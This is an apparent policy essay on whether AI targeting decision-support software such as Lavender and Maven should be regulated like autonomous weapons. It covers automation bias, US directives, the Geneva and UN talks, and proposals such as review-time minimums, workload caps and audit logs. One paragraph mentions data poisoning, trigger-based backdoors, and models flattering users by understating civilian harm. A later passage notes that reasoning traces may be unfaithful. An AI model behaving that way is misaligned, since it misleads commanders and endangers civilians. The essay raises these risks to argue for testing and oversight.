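The argument starts from the claim that autonomous weapons are objectionable because nobody makes an informed judgement about each attack. A user activates the weapon, which later selects targets the user has never seen. A decision support system can remove the same judgement if it produces recommendations faster than staff can examine them, even though someone still approves each one. If the lack of judgement justifies limits on the weapon, it also justifies limits on this use of the software.

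Some objections to autonomous weapons do not apply to decision support systems (DSS), such as the concern that a weapon may behave unpredictably after launch or that civilians may enter an area its user thought was empty. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it and depends on that assessment staying valid. A DSS instead informs an assessment that a person has yet to make. Limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate therefore have no obvious counterpart for a program that ranks names.

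Whether a DSS has removed human judgement is a factual question about a particular army. Suppose software nominates 100 people, ten of them wrongly. If reviewers catch none of the ten mistakes, the army attacks the same people that an autonomous weapon running the same software would have. If they catch eight, it attacks two people by mistake instead of ten. The rejection rate alone does not distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Reviewers who rejected ten names at random would have the same rejection rate as reviewers who rejected exactly the ten mistakes, but would catch only one mistake on average.

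### How far the proponents go

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that decision-support software merely assists people. Drawing on reports about Israeli practice in Gaza, they argue that it now helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They urge regulators to address this neglected technology as well as autonomous weapons, though one can accept that proposal without wanting identical rules for both.

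Blanchard and Bruun write that, at worst, armed forces use a decision support system (DSS) as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves its recommendations. But overall they find more differences than similarities between the two technologies. They set out three options for states: adding DSS to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They find all three defensible and recommend that states at least consider a separate process.

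The proposal closest to a common set of rules is in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to decision support, because the software shapes the choice before a person considers it. But the duties they propose, such as careful review of each AI-generated target, suit a tool that advises people, and they do not propose a ban.

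Other dangers have little to do with haste. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data, or tamper with the model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A model might also produce the answers its users want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, but those experiments do not show how common the failures are in military use. A reviewer with plenty of time could still miss them, so the models need technical testing as well as human review.

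The ICRC treats autonomous weapons and decision support differently. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it wants a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others. Blanchard and Bruun report that, for decision support, the ICRC has stressed human judgement and called for legal reviews of certain systems. Applying the same rules to both would go much further. An army barred from using weapons that select people by themselves would also have to stop using software that nominates people as targets, however carefully its analysts checked the names.

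### Refusal and responsibility

Defenders of decision support reply that a person can still refuse. If an operator falls asleep, a target nomination leads to no attack, whereas an autonomous weapon carries on. Refusal is also a practical possibility, since the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were less willing to strike on a machine's information than on a human analyst's.

But some autonomous weapons also have a supervisor who can stop an attack, and critics still object to them. A supervisor with five seconds and no picture of the target can do little with that power, and an officer with 20 seconds and a name is in much the same position. To refuse for good reasons, either of them needs evidence beyond the machine's output, time to consult it and superiors who will accept a refusal. The Israeli officer B. described pressure for more targets, and an officer under that pressure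 may be able to reject one doubtful name but not forty.

Another reply is that the commander remains responsible. Governments have accepted this principle for autonomous weapons too, so it is no reason to treat decision support more leniently. The principle also applies mainly after an attack. Fear of punishment may make a commander more careful, but it does not provide the evidence that would expose a mistake.

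Responsibility can be hard to establish, too, because many people shape an automated system's output, from its designers to its users. Blanchard and Bruun expect this problem to arise earlier in the targeting process with a DSS than with an autonomous weapon. Software might put a building on a list months before anyone plans to attack it. US Central Command could not say whether AI had helped to select the target of the strike that killed the Iraqi student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An investigator would struggle to hold anyone accountable for an AI recommendation that the command could not identify.

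### Too many tools, and the cost of delay

Armed forces also use decision support for maintenance, supplies and forecasting conflicts. Human review of each output makes sense for a list of people to attack, but not for a list of spare parts. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if talks on autonomous weapons included decision support, they would either have to cover only the few such systems most like weapons or become too superficial to be useful.

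A rule that covered only targeting software would be more manageable but still miss some important tools. The evidence against Christo included a machine translation, and few armies would classify a translation program as a targeting system. A rule about the decision to strike could cover translation programs by requiring the approving officer to know which evidence came from software and to have a person check the parts the case depends on.

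Limits could also deprive civilians of the benefit of better information. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which a target is about to move, and an analyst asks the software for a new plan using only aircraft already nearby. The software generates one, shows that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the risk that the target will escape. If a rule delayed the new estimate, they might call off the strike, but they might also go ahead based on the old estimate.

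Regulators could reduce this drawback by delaying only outputs that make an attack more likely. A warning that children are in the building should reach the crew immediately, and nobody should have to wait before cancelling a strike. An estimate of civilian harm is harder to classify because it can favour either attacking or holding back. An estimate that is too low makes the strike look more acceptable, so it needs as much scrutiny as a target nomination.

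### Regulating by function

Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system's function depends on its settings, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements, as well as its design. Patriot, for example, has both manual and automatic modes. Some experimental programmes connect decision support to fire control so that the software automatically directs a weapon towards the target, which leaves very few steps between a recommendation and an attack.

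A regulator who looks at function would ask what a person does before each strike:

| Use of the system | If the person does nothing | Who judges the particular attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon selects and attacks without supervision | Attack proceeds | Nobody |
| Weapon attacks unless a supervisor intervenes | Attack proceeds | Supervisor, given enough time and information |
| Software nominates and an officer approves within seconds | No attack | Nobody in any meaningful sense |
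| Software nominates and an analyst checks separate evidence | No attack | Analyst |

Under rules based on labels, the hurried officer is exempt from limits that apply to the weapon's supervisor, even if the supervisor knows more about the target. A rule based on function would cover both. It would exempt spare-parts software and allow an analyst who already checks nominations properly to continue doing so. It could also prevent contradictory rules for equipment whose category changes with its settings.

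Functional rules are harder to enforce. Inspectors can examine a missile, but they have to rely on an army's own records to learn how long its officers spent on each target file. An army might also follow the rule in an exercise and abandon it during an offensive. Rival governments could hardly verify each other's conduct, so a functional rule would work better as a national standard, backed by domestic investigators and courts, than as an arms control agreement that depends on mutual inspection.

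### What US policy covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. Designers must ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive does not cover decision support systems (DSS) that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action.

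The gap exists because the directive covers only weapons. It applies when a semi-autonomous weapon finds possible targets and ranks them for its operator, but not when a separate platform such as Maven ranks the same targets, although an operator could defer to either list. Extending the directive would close this gap but would not by itself guarantee careful review. The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate" judgement, so a commander in a hurry might decide that a few seconds were enough.

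US forces still have to follow the law of war, their rules of engagement and their targeting doctrine, which already rules out strikes based solely on a number. But the doctrine does not limit how many recommendations one person may review.

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI, including agents for battle management and decision support. He treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, in which a system may not fully follow its users' intentions. He also ordered contract terms that permit any lawful use of AI. These terms make it harder for suppliers to impose their own restrictions, so the military's internal rules matter more.

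Congress has provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing before that framework is ready, including realistic exercises under time pressure. The exercises are important because a model that performs well on its own may still lead to bad decisions when tired staff use it.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have ratified the protocol to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy instead.

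Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but it is less clear whether decision support systems do. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that a decision support system is a "means" of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a "method" if it influences how forces use weapons. On this view, Lavender would need a review even though it cannot fire a weapon. Governments have not systematically addressed the question.

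A review before deployment is useful because it might reveal, for instance, that a classifier's training data included civil defence workers, or that an interface hides the age of its intelligence. But an army can later change how it uses the software, such as by lowering the score cut-off that the lawyers approved. Reviewers should therefore examine the whole procedure, including the cut-off, the expected number of nominations and the time for each check, and repeat the review when any of these changes substantially. Governments conduct the reviews themselves and rarely publish them, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review covered the whole procedure or was repeated after a change.

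### Voluntary commitments on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use to understand a system's capabilities and limitations and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment applies to military AI in general, so it covers targeting software as well as weapons.

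The declaration is not legally binding, and the trials with physicians suggest that training is only a partial remedy. An analyst who understands automation bias still cannot investigate a target in 20 seconds. The clause would be more effective if armed forces combined training with access to separate evidence and limits on workload.

Support for voluntary rules has also weakened among the major powers. Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian summary of Reuters reporting, says that only 35 of the more than 80 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its non-binding principles. The principles included human responsibility and clear chains of command, and the United States and China did not endorse them. Officials described a dilemma: a country that restrained itself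 might fall behind rivals that did not.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts drafts the proposals.

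The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A DSS that only recommends targets does not meet this description. The status of a system with a hurried human approver is less clear, because it depends on what counts as an intervention. If pressing a button is enough, a government could exclude almost any weapon from the definition by adding an approval screen. If an intervention requires informed judgement, the definition could cover the uses of decision support that worry critics most.

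The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the experts that automation bias threatens meaningful human control. This concern already connects the two debates, because a person supervising an autonomous weapon may defer to it just as an analyst defers to a target list.

On 5 September 2026 the parties agreed on a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An analyst checking a decision support system's recommendation would need the system to have much the same qualities, so their removal also makes the text less useful as a model for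 decision support. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States sought flexibility on the passages about human judgement, and that both it and Russia prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty.

By then 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its members. Decisions required consensus, so this majority could not start negotiations by itself.

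The convention's review conference in November showed the effect of this rule. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a rulebook. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Early on 21 November the conference settled on a weaker plan.

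The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. It may propose a binding protocol, but governments have not committed to adopting one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both judgements are reasonable, because the group has gone from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one, but the same governments can still block the result in 2028. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems, so decision support will probably remain outside it unless the definition changes.

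### The General Assembly's separate track

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records 165 votes in favour in committee, with only North Korea and Russia opposed. The resolution put targeting software on the agenda but separated it from the more advanced talks on autonomous weapons.

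The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2025. UN voting records show 167 votes in favour and five against, including Russia, Israel and now the United States. The resolution called for informal exchanges in Geneva, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, organised to discuss opportunities, risks and possible rules.

In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes the first meeting, held in June 2026. Participants discussed Maven and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions about killing people, but reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

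A complete ban on AI in targeting would avoid having to define meaningful review, but it would also prohibit software that detects civilians or helps a crew avoid a hospital. A voluntary pledge would allow these uses, but governments could interpret it as they liked. For example, they might disagree about whether an officer who approves a name supplied by AI has made a human decision or one in which AI took part.

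The disagreement continued when the Assembly's disarmament committee met in October. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, and Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. The United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence". That objection does not address ordinary targeting software, which is far from superintelligent but can still endanger civilians.

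GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the Geneva exchanges could develop into a single forum for military AI, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult. Binding rules under the weapons convention require consensus. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote despite objections, but the resolution would not bind governments as a treaty does.

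In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe how discussions of autonomous weapons also expanded to New York in 2025. Diplomats could use that overlap to apply lessons from the weapons talks to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun recommend this, but also want research on questions the weapons talks have neglected, such as how collecting data on whole populations affects human rights.

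### Minimum review times

Armed forces could set procedural limits without waiting for a treaty. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, but do not specify how long a careful review takes. A minimum review time would make this duty easier to enforce.

Suppose an army requires two reviewers to separately spend at least 30 minutes on each person nominated as a target. Forty reviewers working ten-hour days could review at most 400 names a day. If the software supplied 1,000, commanders would need 60 more reviewers or would have to leave 600 names for later. Under this rule, the army could not approve names faster than reviewers could check them.

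A commander might reasonably object that 30 minutes is too long for a tank in open country and too short for a man linked to an armed group only by his phone records. The minimum should depend on how uncertain the identification is and how dangerous a delay would be. A Patriot crew facing an apparent missile cannot wait half an hour, but an army that has found a suspected junior militant asleep at home usually can.

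Commanders could abuse an exemption for urgent threats by calling every target urgent. They should have to record the threat and explain why waiting was too dangerous, so that someone outside the unit can check their reasons later. A minimum time gives staff the opportunity to investigate, but an officer could still open a file and let the time pass without examining it.

### Limits on nominations per reviewer

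A cap on workload would address the possibility that people check less carefully as the number of nominations grows. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes when given ten nominations a day but 30 per cent when given 60. On average, the reviewer would miss 0.2 mistakes a day with the smaller workload and 4.2 with the larger one, which is 21 times as many missed mistakes for six times as many nominations.

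These rates are invented, and an army would have to measure its own before choosing a cap. It could add to the new nominations some old files on people it had wrongly suspected and later cleared, with safeguards to ensure that none could lead to a strike. Airport security agencies test screeners in a similar way, by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images. If reviewers caught too few of the planted mistakes, the army would lower the cap.

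Such a test would measure whether people were really checking the system's output, which is the central issue in the comparison with autonomous weapons. It would also discourage commanders from meeting the cap by adding untrained reviewers. The results would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes if they learned to recognise the planted files, or if the old mistakes were easier to spot than new ones.

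A cap on nominations could substantially hamper an army in a large war, when it may need to find thousands of vehicles quickly. A cap that covered only people, homes and other doubtful sites would hamper it less than one that also covered clearly identified military equipment. Software could still help commanders decide which nominations to spend limited review time on, as long as they did not treat a high score as proof.

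### Logs of AI use

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose keeping logs that would let investigators audit a system's output, and naming a person accountable for each attack that involved AI recommendations. A name alone reveals little about how that person made the decision, so the log should preserve the software version, the cut-off in use and any warnings on the screen, as well as the details researchers would need to judge Maven's effects. After the Minab strike, such a record could have shown who saw the alerts.

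The memo also calls for models to keep traces of their reasoning that are faithful as well as human-readable. These could help investigators find mistakes, but a model's written explanation does not always match the process that produced its answer. Investigators therefore need the original data and settings even when an explanation is available. A classifier that only gives a score may produce no written reasoning at all.

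Armies have good reason to keep targeting logs secret during a war, since an enemy could learn from them how to avoid detection. They can still give military investigators or a cleared parliamentary committee access to the logs, and later publish overall figures for errors and rejected nominations. Recording a strike does not prevent it, but staff may check more carefully if they know someone will examine their reasons.

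### Judgements reserved for people

Some proposals would reserve particular judgements for people, however accurate the software became. The clearest diplomatic example is a 2025 UN resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI. UN records show 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have separately committed themselves to human control over nuclear use, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons.

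In conventional targeting, an army could require a person to decide whether someone is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The rule would have to make that person record a conclusion and the evidence for it, preferably before seeing the software's score, so that approval is more than a signature. The person could still use software to find documents or compare images. The requirement would also partly answer the dignity objection, because someone would have to consider the individual and not just accept a profile.

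People should also set the cut-off that the software uses to separate suspects from everyone else. In the hypothetical territory used earlier to explain Lavender's error rate, lowering the cut-off added mostly civilians to the list. If staff had to investigate a random sample of 300 added names before a commander could approve the change, they would expect to find only about ten militants. The commander would then have a clear reason to reject the change before anyone attacked the people on the longer list.
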